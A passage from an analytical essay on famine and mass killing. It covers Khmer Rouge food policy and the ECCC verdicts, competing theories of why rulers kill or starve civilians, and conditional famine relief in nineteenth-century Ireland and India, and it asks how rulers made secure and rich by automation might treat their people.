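| 1978 | $61.6 million | $22.0 million | 110,000 tons | 503,000 |

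Cambodia also sold other goods, so the true rice tonnages were probably lower, unless rice sold for much less than the planners hoped. Exports on this scale could have deprived hundreds of thousands of people of their food. But they were only a few per cent of the planned amount, and too small to explain hunger among nearly all of Cambodia's seven million people. Much of the missing food must have gone to the army and the state's stores, or never been grown because farming had gone so badly.

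### New people and base people

The party divided civilians by where they lived on the day it won the war. "Base people" came from rural areas that the party already controlled. Those who had lived under the defeated government became "new people", or "17 April people". Many of them were peasants who had fled to the towns to escape the fighting, so the label did not reliably indicate class. New people received the worst food, housing, work and medical care. In its slogans, the party called them prisoners of war and parasitic plants.

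The party explained this distrust in an August 1975 article in its youth magazine. It held that the dispossessed classes were in conflict with the revolution whether they wanted to be or not, though how much depended on how far they clung to their old ideas. It also told former students to remake themselves as peasants through farm labour. In principle, then, the party was conditioning decent treatment on reform, as a paternalist would. But new people could never be sure they had met the condition, and starvation itself could count as a failure to meet it. One woman went to hospital in 1977 so thin that her knees looked bigger than her head, and the staff told her she had an illness of consciousness.

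Hunger was worst in the north-west, the country's traditional rice bowl, because the party gave it especially high quotas. In 1976 the party also decided that the region needed more workers and ordered 500,000 to 800,000 new people there, to places that had no food or shelter for them. The historian Ben Kiernan found that about 3,000 to 5,000 people starved to death that year in Preah Net Preah alone. The east had better rations and fewer executions while Sao Phim, a popular veteran of the movement, ran it. The party leadership distrusted him and purged the region, and he shot himself as security officers came to arrest him.

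In June 1977 the party awarded a red flag to Tram Kak, a district in the south-west, as a model for the country. But the tribunal later found that the district had suffered periods of acute food shortage, and that people there, especially new people, had died of malnutrition, overwork and sickness.

### What the tribunal decided

That finding comes from the trial of Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, and Khieu Samphan, the head of state. The ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) covers the Tram Kak cooperatives, two dam sites and a military airfield. The judges described the cooperatives and worksites as the party's main instrument of class struggle, which it used to create a strictly controlled labour force. They found that people there worked under threat of death and without enough food or medical care, and that many died as a result. They classed the crimes there as murder, enslavement,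 political persecution, enforced disappearance and attacks on human dignity.

Prosecutors had also charged the two men with extermination, which means killing on a massive scale, at the cooperatives and worksites. The judges found extermination at the security centres and against two minorities, the Cham and the Vietnamese, but did not list it among the crimes at the cooperatives and worksites. Famine itself was not among the charges, so the court did not have to decide how many people had starved across the country or whether the leaders had wanted them to.

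For murder, the court applied a standard called *dolus eventualis*, which covers a person who foresees that his conduct will probably kill and accepts the risk. It did not require proof that the leaders wanted anyone dead. In *Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan (ECCC Sup. Ct. Chamber)*, the appeal judges upheld that standard in 2022 and held Khieu Samphan responsible for deaths from the conditions at the sites. Nuon Chea had died before his appeal was heard. The court thus treated deaths from hunger and exhaustion as murder, but the state of mind it required is close to what Marcus calls reckless, his second degree of famine crime.

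### How many people died

Most estimates of total deaths under the regime fall between 1.4 and 2.2 million. The tribunal's appeal court used a range of 1.5 to 2 million, and UN News (2022) puts the toll at nearly a quarter of the population. A demographic study for the tribunal attributed about half of the deaths to living conditions and the rest to direct violence. That implies about 700,000 to 1.1 million deaths from living conditions, which is in the middle of DeFalco's range for the famine.

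The split between deaths from violence and deaths from hunger is much less certain than the total. Survivors often buried the dead in unmarked places, and investigators have done hardly any forensic work on the mass graves. It is also unclear how to classify the death of someone who caught malaria after a year of eating gruel, or of someone cadres shot for stealing food. DeFalco's upper figure of 1.5 million could be right only if hunger and disease killed considerably more people than violence did, or if the total toll was higher than most estimates.

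### Why people starved

The timing of the famine counts against former leaders' claims that drought, war damage and foreign saboteurs caused it, although the war had done enormous harm to farming. In 1975, with the fighting barely over, there were food shortages but apparently no widespread famine. The state left most of that year's small crop in the villages and had not yet imposed communal eating everywhere. China's gift can't have made much difference, since it was only about 4% of what the country normally ate in a year. Mass starvation began in 1976, when the quotas and bans took hold. Drought reduced harvests across South-East Asia in 1977, but none of Cambodia's neighbours had a famine.

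Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from Phnom Penh in January 1979, amid great disorder, and that year's harvest came to about a third of what the country needed. The world's press predicted mass starvation. There was famine in some places, but most people survived by fishing, foraging and growing maize, cassava and bananas. DeFalco takes this as proof that Cambodians could avoid mass famine when the government left them alone. He somewhat understates the help they had, because the new government suspended the tax on grain and fed the towns with foreign aid, so farmers could keep their whole crop. Still, the Khmer Rouge had not allowed people to forage or to keep what they grew.

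Philip Short, a biographer of Pol Pot, told the tribunal that the leaders had failed to supervise local officials, who cut rations to meet the demand for rice. He said the leaders had not set out to control people through starvation rations. The official ration was generous, which supports his view. So does a speech to the party in December 1976, probably by Pol Pot, which admitted that three-quarters of the country had failed to feed people adequately. The speaker would have had little reason to call this a failure if the leaders had intended it.

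But the same speech shows that the leaders knew about the hunger two years before they lost power. The remedy it proposed was to follow the party's line more strictly. Other warnings had reached them. In mid-1976 the minister for social affairs, Ieng Thirith, toured the north-west and saw homeless people working in the sun with diarrhoea and malaria. She concluded that enemy agents had infiltrated the administration, and a purge followed. Ke Pauk, who ran the northern region, reported by telegram that "the enemy" was complaining about starvation, and that he had arrested the former heads of cooperatives. Another man was killed after being accused of attending meetings to discuss starvation and overwork.

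Officials gave false harvest figures out of fear, but the leaders had created that fear, and they could see thin workers when they visited the dams. DeFalco concedes that the leaders may not have foreseen the famine when they adopted their policies, and that no single document proves when they understood it. He concludes from the evidence as a whole that they came to know thousands of people were starving, and put the revolution first.

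The wish to punish class enemies explains who suffered most better than it explains why there was a famine. New people died in especially large numbers, and the contempt in the slogans was real. But base people also starved, and were subject to the same rules on cooking, gardens and foraging. The party also wanted the population to grow, and the ECCC found that it forced couples to marry and have children for that purpose, which makes little sense if it was trying to starve the country. The party generally shot or clubbed the particular people it wanted dead, as it did at least 11,742 prisoners from S-21.

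### What feeding people would have cost

Rice was not cheap for this regime. At the planners' price, a year's rice for one person was worth about $44 abroad, so feeding seven million people would have used rice worth some $300 million a year. The party had hardly any other way to pay for the industry it wanted, so even an indifferent government with the same ambitions might have taken too much rice. To that extent, the famine resembles the Soviet one and is weak evidence of what rulers do when helping people costs them almost nothing.

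Foreign food is a better test, because China was giving it away and other countries might have done the same. The leaders expelled the relief organizations and apparently declined Mao's second offer, yet they accepted 60,500 tons of food. Secrecy was in practice a condition of accepting it, though not a formally agreed one. The leaders were willing to depend on China for fuel and weapons, but not to let the population rely openly on foreigners for food.

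The ban on foraging is the strongest evidence of an ideological motive, because practical aims don't fully explain it. People looking for snails were not planting rice, and Pol Pot hoped to turn tons of river fish into fertilizer. But starving people plant badly, and the ban also applied to the old and the very young, who did little work in the fields. Taking a family's last pot gave the state almost nothing, and enforcing the rule against private meals took repeated searches. This was blocking, since the party was working to stop people from supplying themselves. The people it hurt included the peasants in whose name the party ruled.

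Even wanting plenty could be dangerous. Before his execution, Hu Nim wrote a confession accusing Nhim Ros, who ran the north-west, of wanting "a system of plenty" based on tractors and machinery instead of human labour, and called this Nhim's "fundamental anti-party position". Because Hu Nim wrote under torture, the confession is poor evidence of what Nhim believed, but it indicates what Hu Nim expected his interrogators to regard as treason.

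The party did promise abundance, with full stomachs, electricity and factories even in remote areas. If the three-ton harvests had been real, the communal kitchens could have served much more than gruel, and most of those who starved would probably have lived. But the party would still have had strong reasons to keep its ban on private food, and anyone the cadres shut out of the kitchen would have had no legal way to eat.

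## Whether ideology or strategy explains mass killing and deprivation

The Khmer Rouge had a practical reason for taking villagers' rice, because they could export it, but their reason for taking cooking pots was mainly doctrinal. Political scientists who have compared many governments that killed or starved civilians disagree about whether practical or doctrinal reasons usually matter more. The answer affects how we should expect a rich ruler whom nobody can challenge to behave.

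### Killing as a means to an end

Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) makes the best-known case for the strategic view. He defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years, including people who starve because a government deliberately takes or blocks their food. He argues that the idea usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, who adopt it when they think it will achieve their most important goals or remove a threat that milder methods have not. They need obedient soldiers or police, but often don't need active public support. Popular hatred is therefore unnecessary, and it predicts mass killing poorly, since mass killing is rare even though many countries have bitter ethnic divisions.

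Gregory Stanton, in a review also titled *Final Solutions*, summarizes the thesis as a rational choice by elites who want to gain or keep power. That fits some of Valentino's eight case studies better than others. In Guatemala and Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, governments killed villagers to defeat guerrillas. In the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia, communist leaders wanted to abolish private farming, and millions of peasants would not give up their land and grain unless forced. Killing and starvation were means to that goal, but a ruler without the doctrine would not have had it. Valentino allows for this by counting ideological objectives among leaders' goals. In the decision rule, these rulers' objection to private farming belongs under s.

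In *Draining the Sea* (2004), Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay examined 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000. They found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others, especially where the guerrillas had strong civilian support or posed a serious military threat. Guerrillas depend on villagers for food, shelter and information, so a government that cannot catch the fighters may attack the villagers instead. Ethiopia's conduct in Tigray fits this pattern.

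But governments also kill people who are already firmly under their control. In *Genocidal Consolidation*, Eelco van der Maat reports that roughly 40% of episodes of mass violence, including those in Rwanda and Cambodia, targeted people in territory the perpetrators securely held. Other scholars have explained these episodes by the leaders' ideology or treated them as unique. Van der Maat thinks the leaders were trying to defeat rivals within their own elite. If he is right, a ruler keeps a strategic motive for mass killing until he feels safe from his own generals and ministers as well as from rebels.

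Killing after a victory may also be bad strategy. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) describes a study by Uzonyi and Hanania of all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. Governments that committed mass killings during a war had longer periods of peace afterwards, which Uzonyi and Hanania attribute to the damage to the opposition's ability to fight. Governments that began killing after the war faced renewed conflict sooner, because they had created new grievances without weakening their opponents. A winner therefore has some reason to leave the losers alone, but only while they could take up arms again.

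### A model in which workers are worth keeping alive

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, modelled when killing is advantageous. They predicted that it is most likely in countries where natural resource rents (income from oil, gas or diamonds beyond the cost of extracting them) are large, the population is polarized, institutions limit how unequally rulers can share the rents, and labour is unproductive.

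A simplified version shows how these conditions fit together. A country has two groups, and the one in power chooses whether to kill members of the other. The ruling group has A members and the other has B. Institutions require the rulers to share the yearly rents, R, equally among everyone alive. The rulers also gain t a year from the work of each member of the other group, through taxes or trade. Killing d people, at a cost equivalent to k a year, benefits the rulers if

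R × [A/(A + B − d) − A/(A + B)] > t × d + k

The left side is the extra rent the rulers collect when fewer people share it. The right side is the work they lose plus the expense and risks of the violence, including rebellion or foreign sanctions.

Suppose each group has five million members and oil brings in $10 billion a year, of which the rulers get half. If they killed half the other group, their share would rise to two-thirds, an extra $1.67 billion a year. If each victim's work had been worth $1,000 a year to them, they would lose $2.5 billion a year, so even rulers with no conscience would refrain. If that work had been worth only $200, they would lose $500 million and come out $1.17 billion ahead, before the cost of the violence. They would break even if each victim's work had been worth about $667 a year.

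Esteban and his co-authors tested their predictions on data about countries and individual ethnic groups, and the results confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds. But oil states differ from others in many ways, and their governments can afford larger armies. High rents do not lead to violence everywhere. Kuwait and Qatar live on oil and gas and provide generously for their citizens. This is compatible with the model because neither country has a large rival group with a claim on the money.

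AI that replaced workers would reduce t to zero, and all national income would then resemble oil money. Rulers would lose a selfish reason to keep people alive, much as L Rudolf L expects states to lose their reason to educate them. But the left side of the inequality could also shrink. Rulers who can already keep all the income gain nothing by reducing the number of claimants, so the selfish motive to do so is strongest in rulers who have to share the income but don't want to. A law that divided a fixed fraction of AI income equally among all citizens would put rulers in that position.

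Such a ruler would also have to want the extra money. In the earlier example, where a year's comfortable living costs $5 per person, killing a million people would save him $5 million a year. A very small positive w, or a very small risk of provoking a revolt, would be enough to stop him. The saving would matter more to an owner who competes with other owners and measures success by his share of the total.

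### Who counts as a threat

Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) is the main statistical evidence for the ideological view. She compared 126 state failures between 1955 and 1997, such as civil wars and government collapses, to see which led to genocide or politicide, the mass killing of people for their political allegiance. The risk was about two and a half times as high where the ruling elite held an exclusionary ideology, which she defined as a belief in an overriding purpose that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. Other factors also affected the risk, including autocratic rule and earlier genocides.

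Scott Straus, in *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), looked for the origin of such beliefs in the stories that leaders tell about whom a country belongs to. He compared Rwanda and Sudan, where governments committed genocide, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, which had serious crises but no genocide. Leaders were more likely to treat other groups as inherently dangerous in a crisis if the country's founders had described the nation as belonging to one group. Where founders had promoted a nation of many peoples, later leaders found genocide harder to conceive and to justify.

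Jonathan Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, argues that both sides of the debate distinguish ideology from strategy in the wrong way. He agrees with Valentino that leaders kill to achieve something, but he denies that every leader in their position would have thought killing necessary. In 1915 the Ottoman government feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia, its enemy in the First World War. Most Armenians did not side with Russia, the government had milder ways to protect itself, and other empires with similar fears about their minorities did not try to annihilate them. Only leaders who already believed certain things about Armenians saw genocide as a security measure.

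He calls such leaders security hardliners. They describe civilians as threats, accuse them of serious crimes and deny having anything in common with them. They also praise violence as tough and dutiful, promise that it will bring great benefits and insist there is no alternative. Hardliners need not be utopian. Leader Maynard's four main cases are Stalin's repression, the Guatemalan civil war, the Rwandan genocide and the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, and democracies carried out the bombing.

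Hardliners' fears can lead them to weaken themselves. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it much less able to resist the German invasion four years later. Guatemala's military government massacred Maya villagers to defeat left-wing guerrillas, but the massacres drove many Maya to join the guerrillas. Valentino could answer that leaders make mistakes, and that a strategy can be rational given the information they have. But if leaders repeatedly misjudge the same kind of people in the same way, their beliefs explain those mistakes better than their circumstances do.

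Sceptics point out that few perpetrators of mass killing are ideologues, and that many want promotion or do what their comrades do. Leader Maynard accepts this. Some perpetrators believe the official justification deeply, some accept it half-heartedly, and some only pretend to. He thinks ideology still matters for the last group, because it determines what their superiors reward and whom they have to attack to fit in. He also thinks that mass killing generally requires substantial parts of society to support it or at least acquiesce, while Valentino stresses how little active support leaders need. The two claims are compatible, since people can acquiesce without taking part.

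Mukesh Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, puts both motives into one economic model. In the model, attackers want territory but also care about other people, and how much they care depends on group identity. This degree of care plays the same role as w in the decision rule. In data for 1800 to 2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. These associations are weak evidence about motive, because leaders who share a religion with most of their people may still be fighting over land.

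### Leaders who came to power by revolution

In *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016), Nam Kyu Kim tested whether radical beliefs themselves contribute to mass killing or whether upheaval causes both. Kim looked at leaders long after the upheaval was over, using data from 1955 to 2004 and an existing list of revolutionary leaders, defined as those who had personally helped to overthrow their society's main institutions. Leaders who had only replaced one elite with another, for example through a coup, did not count as revolutionary.

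Revolutionary leaders were more likely than others to start a genocide or politicide, but leaders who had seized power unlawfully without a revolution had no significant increase in risk. For revolutionary leaders, the risk was higher just after the revolution, as the upheaval theory predicts, but also after ten to twenty-five years in power. When Kim separated the leaders by belief, only those with exclusionary ideologies had a significantly greater risk.

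Kim gives several reasons why such leaders might kill, not all of them ideological. People who start revolutions tolerate great risks, since most revolutions fail. Those who succeed have often learned that violence works, and they command loyal parties and armies hardened by years of fighting. These traits could explain why revolutionaries kill more than other rulers, but they less easily explain why the increase appears only among those with exclusionary ideologies. However, genocides are rare, so the results rest on few cases. Researchers who know that a leader committed genocide may also be quicker to classify his ideology as exclusionary.

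A ruler can still be insecure after ten or twenty years in office. Stalin had dominated the Soviet Union for about a decade when he began the Great Terror, and he still feared rivals and a coming war. Kim's finding is therefore evidence against the theory that revolutionaries kill only in the chaos of taking power, but it is less informative about rulers who have nothing left to fear.

### Ideological fanaticism and the ten worst atrocities

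In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors blame ideology for most of the worst violence of the past two centuries. They define fanaticism by three traits that reinforce one another: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including mass violence, to win.

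Each trait is a matter of degree, and the most dangerous fanatics are high in all three. An open-minded Nazi might come to change his views, and someone who hated a group but rejected violence would be unlikely to kill anyone. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

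Althaus and his co-authors identified 116 atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths. They consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the mass killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. They attribute the other two mainly to greed (King Leopold II's rule in the Congo) and competition between great powers (the First World War). In a second count, limited to events with more than 500,000 deaths, they attribute 174 million deaths (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones. The remaining deaths, about 15%, are in neither class.

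These results do less to settle the argument with Valentino than they seem to. The researchers use "major driver" to mean one of the handful of most important causes, and they say competition for power was present in essentially every atrocity. Someone could therefore use the same list to argue that strategy was a major driver of all ten. The list also leaves out fanatical rulers who did not kill on this scale, so it cannot show how much fanaticism raises the risk. Harff's and Kim's comparisons are better suited to that question.

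The ranking depends on judgements that Althaus and colleagues disclose, and they note that they are not historians. They divide the Second World War into three entries. If they adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the top ten and reduce the fanatical entries from eight to seven. The starting date of 1800 matters more. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before then, and the Mongol conquests, which critics cite as slaughter that needed no fanaticism, came centuries earlier. The researchers also see some fanaticism in the two entries they don't class as fanatical, in the form of colonial racism and fervent nationalism. If almost any belief that accompanies a massacre can count as fanatical, the finding becomes hard to disprove.

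Critics have also called the finding circular because the list admits only intentional mass killing. This is not quite fair, since rulers can kill deliberately for profit or military advantage, as Leopold's agents did. The treatment of famine has a larger effect on the numbers. The researchers include the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 because they believe Stalin deliberately made it worse, which historians still dispute. They leave out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, because they think nobody intended those people to starve. For the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt, another Chinese war of the period, they count all deaths, although they estimate that only about half came from direct violence.

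Adding the Indian and Chinese famines would raise the total in the second count from 253 million to about 310 million. If neither famine was counted as the work of fanatics, the fanatical share would fall from 69% to 56%. If the Great Leap Forward was counted, which seems reasonable because the policy was so closely tied to Maoist doctrine, the share would be 66%. Either way, fanaticism was involved in most of the deaths.

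Althaus and colleagues exclude accidental deaths because they want to know what people value for its own sake. They argue that advanced technology should eventually prevent famines that nobody wants, so who suffers will increasingly depend on the intentions of the powerful. The decision rule implies the same when c is close to zero. But a ruler can withhold food for doctrinal reasons without wanting anyone to die, as the Khmer Rouge apparently did when they banned foraging. Excluding famines that lack proof of intent therefore removes much of the evidence about such rulers.

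Some critics think the imbalance of power matters more than the values of the powerful. On this view, European colonizers would have taken land from weaker peoples whatever they believed, so the remedy is to give potential victims the means to fight back, which would protect them from both greedy and fanatical rulers. But great inequality of power does not always lead to massacres, and when it doesn't, the intentions of the stronger side are part of the reason.

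### Rulers who are secure and rich

The theories differ most about a ruler whom nobody can overthrow and whose wealth comes from machines.

| Theory | Why rulers kill or starve civilians | What security and automated wealth would change |
|---|---|---|
| Valentino on guerrilla war | Villagers support the rebels | The motive disappears |
| Van der Maat on elite rivalry | Violence helps a leader defeat rivals in his own elite | The motive disappears if no insider can threaten him |
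| Esteban and colleagues on rents | Fewer people share the income | The value of labour no longer restrains him, but he gains nothing by killing if he can already keep everything |
| Valentino on communist killing | People resist a new social order | The motive lasts as long as he wants that order and people resist it |
| Leader Maynard on hardliners | Leaders see civilians as a threat | It depends on whether his beliefs allow him to feel safe |
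| Althaus and colleagues on fanaticism | Fanatics think their enemies deserve to suffer | The motive remains, and he can act on it more easily |

The strategic theories mostly support the cheap-sharing argument. A ruler with no rivals has no rebels to starve out, and one who already owns everything has no rents to recover. But the theories also explain why rulers hold back, and some of those reasons would disappear too, since nobody would need the victims' labour and survivors could not start another war. A ruler with only practical motives would then have little reason either to harm people or to spare them, so a small amount of kindness or malice could decide the matter.

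On Leader Maynard's account, a ruler who faces no real threat may never feel secure. An Ottoman minister afraid of Russian soldiers might have relaxed if Russia had surrendered. But a leader who believes that an entire people is conspiring against the nation can treat their quietness as evidence that they are hiding something. Complete surveillance might reassure him, or it might keep turning up remarks that he finds suspicious. Past rulers offer little guidance, because even the most powerful could still lose a war or be killed by a bodyguard.

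Althaus and colleagues identify only three authoritarian states where a fanatical ideology clearly governs today: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output, so they are unlikely to control the most advanced AI. The researchers worry more that fanatics could take over a powerful state, or that a small group could use AI to gain power without controlling a state.

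All these theories are about killing, which is harder to organize than neglect. Leader Maynard notes that soldiers often struggle to fire at the enemy even when their own lives are at stake, and that most perpetrators find killing civilians distressing at first. An official can leave people's names off a list of those entitled to food without ever seeing them. He only has to accept that they have no claim to it, not that they are dangerous. Rulers who could never persuade their followers to massacre a group might still persuade them to stop providing for it.

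North Korea's government has severely deprived its people without killing on the scale of Stalin or Mao. Althaus and colleagues estimate that the regime is responsible for a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades. Nearly half of the country's 26 million people are malnourished, and South Koreans are more than twenty times as wealthy. The researchers treat the comparison between the two Koreas as close to a natural experiment on ideology, while others credit the South's better institutions. The regime also has a strategic reason to isolate its people, because they might turn against it if they could travel and trade freely. That reason would disappear if nobody could overthrow the regime, but its leaders might still believe that their people ought to live this way.

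## Colonial relief given on condition of work, conversion or submission

Nineteenth-century British officials seldom wanted hungry people to die, but they often refused to feed them without conditions. A starving person might first have to break stones, enter a workhouse or give up a farm. In North America, officials also used food to obtain land, obedience and pupils for their schools. Officials can use conditions to save money by keeping applicants away, to change how recipients live, or to get something from them, and great wealth would remove only the first of these reasons.

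### Less eligibility

In 1834 a royal commission on the English Poor Law, the system of local taxes that supported the destitute, recommended the rule now called less eligibility. "Eligible" then meant desirable. The first condition of relief, according to an extract of the commission's report published on The Victorian Web, is that a recipient's situation must not be "really or apparently as eligible" as that of the poorest independent labourer. The commissioners reasoned that labourers would otherwise give up badly paid work for relief. They did not want to abolish relief, and thought strict conditions would make it safer to promise that nobody need starve. Governments that require welfare recipients to work still use a similar argument.

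The workhouse was the main means of attaching conditions to relief. Recipients lived there under discipline and worked for their keep. Officials who could not check whether an applicant was destitute could offer him a place and see whether he took it. The commissioners also objected morally to generous relief, which they called a bounty on "indolence and vice". A society whose machines did the work would not need to push people into low-paid jobs and would have enough to feed some who were not destitute, but the moral objection to idleness would remain.

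The rule works only where relief can be worse than a labourer's life without killing anyone. That was possible in England, where the commissioners found that workhouse meals were usually better than those in labourers' cottages. Irish labourers lived on potatoes and had no cheaper food to turn to. Parliament nevertheless gave Ireland a workhouse system in 1838. Ireland was legally part of the United Kingdom, though historians often compare its government to colonial rule. A speaker in Hansard's *Poor Relief (Ireland) Bill* recalled that George Nicholls, whose report was the basis of the system, had wanted no relief outside the workhouse. Nicholls thought it unwise to adapt the ordinary rules to a case as extreme as famine.

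### Roads, soup and workhouses in Ireland

Blight damaged the Irish potato crop in 1845 and destroyed most of it in 1846. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who oversaw relief, defended the government's response in *The Irish Crisis* (1848). He explains that the government made most relief in the winter of 1846–47 depend on labour, usually building roads. It set wages slightly below the local rate and tried to pay by the task, so that only the destitute would apply. The number of labourers rose from 114,000 in October to 734,000 in March.

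The work test failed to direct relief to those who most needed it. Farmers dismissed their labourers and sent them to the works, and landlords competed to get their tenants onto the lists, while many of the most helpless people could not work at all. Food was so expensive that the wages did not support a family, and Trevelyan admits that people connected with the works starved daily.

In the spring of 1847, the government began to replace the public works with free cooked food. Most recipients had to collect it in person, but few had to work for it, and none had to give up their land. The food itself served as the test of need, because maize porridge soon went sour and nobody could resell it. By July the kitchens were issuing 3,020,712 rations a day, enough for more than a third of the population. Trevelyan reports that deaths from starvation ceased.

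The labour requirement did not make relief cheaper. The public works cost about £4.85 million and the soup kitchens £1.56 million, though the kitchens ran for a shorter time. Dividing the cost of the works by Trevelyan's monthly employment figures gives roughly ten pence a day for each labourer, while a ration of soup cost less than two pence. The same money would therefore have fed a labourer and four relatives, without making hungry people break stones.

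The government closed the last kitchens in September 1847, expecting the harvest and local taxes to replace them. Feeding three million people at two pence each a day would have cost about £9 million a year. Britain could have paid this, since Parliament had voted £20 million in 1833 to compensate slave owners, but it was a large sum. Closing the kitchens is therefore weak evidence of what the same officials would have done if food had cost almost nothing.

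From then on, Irish property owners and tenants paid for relief, and able-bodied people could generally get it only in a workhouse. In northern Dublin, more than 20,000 people were on the relief lists when the kitchens closed. The local guardians, who administered the Poor Law, had room for 400 in their workhouse. By offering workhouse places, with some help from a charitable institution, they cut the lists to about 3,000 in six days. Trevelyan was proud of this result and took it as proof of sound management, but it doesn't show how many of the people who gave up relief to avoid the workhouse had anything to eat.

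### The quarter-acre clause

In March 1847, William Gregory, an MP for Dublin, proposed denying relief, inside or outside the workhouse, to anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre, and to his wife and children, until he gave up the rest of his land. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, MPs approved the clause by 117 votes to 7, to take effect that November.

Gregory's main argument was about fairness to taxpayers, some of whom were nearly destitute themselves. He said a man should not be both a pauper and a farmer. But his supporters also wanted to change Irish society by turning smallholders into wage labourers. When critics warned that the clause would destroy the small farmers, Gregory replied that he did not see what use such farmers could be. Another MP asked how many people would be left destitute if they refused to give up their holdings, but the home secretary had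 made no estimate.

Parliament could have protected taxpayers without taking anyone's farm. Sharman Crawford, the MP for Rochdale, suggested giving relief as a loan secured on the recipient's property, and he tried again in March 1848. In Hansard's *House Of Commons*, an opponent replied that repealing the clause would create men who were "half paupers, half farmers", living in the poorhouse while their potatoes grew. MPs' preference for making people give up land suggests that they wanted to do more than save money, though they may have doubted that starving tenants would ever repay a loan.

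Landlords had a simpler interest in the clause, because they paid all the poor tax on their smallest holdings and could cut their bills by emptying those holdings. Ciarán Ó Murchadha, in *Poor Law Amendment Act of 1847 and the Gregory Clause*, writes that many landlords refused to accept a tenant's land unless he gave up his cottage too. Others pulled down cottages while the families were at the workhouse applying for relief. Defenders of the clause answered that such evictions were illegal, and that a landlord could equally have levelled the house while the tenant was at market.

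Ó Murchadha adds that tenants commonly starved rather than surrender their land, because surrendering it did not guarantee food. The workhouses were full, and officials would not approve enough relief outside them. The clause was still in force in February 1891, when, according to Hansard, an Irish MP asked the government to suspend it in a distressed part of County Cork.

### Providence, markets and weak administration

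Trevelyan called the famine "a direct stroke of an all-wise and all-merciful Providence". He believed it had exposed the deeper causes of Irish poverty, which he took to be dependence on the potato, the division of land into tiny plots and the habit of turning to the government for help. He hoped the Irish would come to eat bread and meat like people in the best parts of England and Scotland. He also opposed state-funded mass emigration, partly because it would give landlords a cheap way to avoid employing their people at home.

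These hopes make Trevelyan a dangerous paternalist rather than a punitive controller. He wrote that relief should be "so unattractive as to furnish no motive to ask for it" unless people had no other means of subsistence.

Historians disagree about how much such beliefs mattered. Peter Gray, in *Famine, Land and Politics* (1999), gives them considerable weight, while Robin Haines, in *Charles Trevelyan and the Great Irish Famine* (2004), argues that later writers made Trevelyan a scapegoat for ministers' decisions. Donnelly, in *The Great Famine and its interpreters, old and new*, describes revisionist historians' unease at the anger that Cecil Woodham-Smith's popular history, *The Great Hunger* (1962), aroused in its reviewers. Kinealy, in *Saving the Irish Poor*, holds that the British government had the resources of an empire and chose not to use them.

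Belief in free trade explains much of what happened in the first winter. The government announced it would not order food from abroad, because it feared merchants would stop importing grain if the state might undercut them. Private cargoes arrived, and the price of maize fell from £19 a ton in mid-February 1847 to £7 10s. by the end of August. Trevelyan thought this vindicated the policy, but the cargoes came too late for those who had starved over the winter.

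Weak administration was also an obstacle. The Board of Works had to supervise 12,000 junior officials and report on 5,000 projects, and in some districts people walked twenty miles to buy meal. But neither free-trade doctrine nor weak administration explains why the government closed the kitchens, because by then grain was much cheaper and officials had shown they could feed three million people a day.

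### Soup and conversion

Some Protestant missionaries attached religious conditions to the food they gave the hungry. On Achill Island, off the west coast of Ireland, Edward Nangle's mission fed children who attended its scriptural schools, and demand for places rose. Catholics called people who converted for food "soupers", and the Irish remembered the accusation for generations.

The historians Desmond Bowen and Irene Whelan accept that the practice occurred but find little evidence that it was widespread. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reports that the vast majority of people who took soup did not have to abandon their faith. The government kitchens were much larger than any mission, and their rules contained no religious test. Each local committee had to include a clergyman of every denomination. Rumours may have done more harm than the missions if they kept devout Catholics away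 from kitchens that would have fed them without conditions.

To a missionary, saving a child's soul mattered far more than the expense of feeding the child. Cheaper food would have let Nangle feed more children on the same terms, but it would have given him no reason to drop the religious lessons. The children might also have learned to read, since mission schools raised literacy in many countries.

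### Temple's pound of grain

More than five million people died in the famine after the rains failed in southern and western India in 1876. Environment & Society Portal's *Government response* describes two kinds of relief: paid labour for those who could work, and free food for small children, the old and the indigent. In January 1877, Sir Richard Temple, the government's famine delegate, cut a man's pay for a full day's work to one pound of grain and one anna, a sixteenth of a rupee. Women and working children got slightly less. The reasoning was that higher pay might make people dependent on relief.

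A pound of uncooked grain provides about 1,600 calories, roughly half of what a man needs for heavy labour. The anna paid with it bought more food, so accounts that omit it make the ration look worse than it was. If a rupee bought twelve pounds of grain, an invented but plausible famine price, the anna bought another three-quarters of a pound. A man who spent it all on grain would have had about 2,800 calories, but he also had to buy salt, vegetables and fuel, and perhaps feed relatives. The Irish kitchens had given a similar ration, about a pound of meal, but most recipients did no labour in return.

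William Cornish, the sanitary commissioner for Madras, objected that nobody could do hard labour on a pound of grain. He recommended at least a pound and a half, with pulses and vegetables. Other officials also objected, but the viceroy, Lord Lytton, supported Temple. Within months the Madras government raised the ration part of the way to Cornish's figure.

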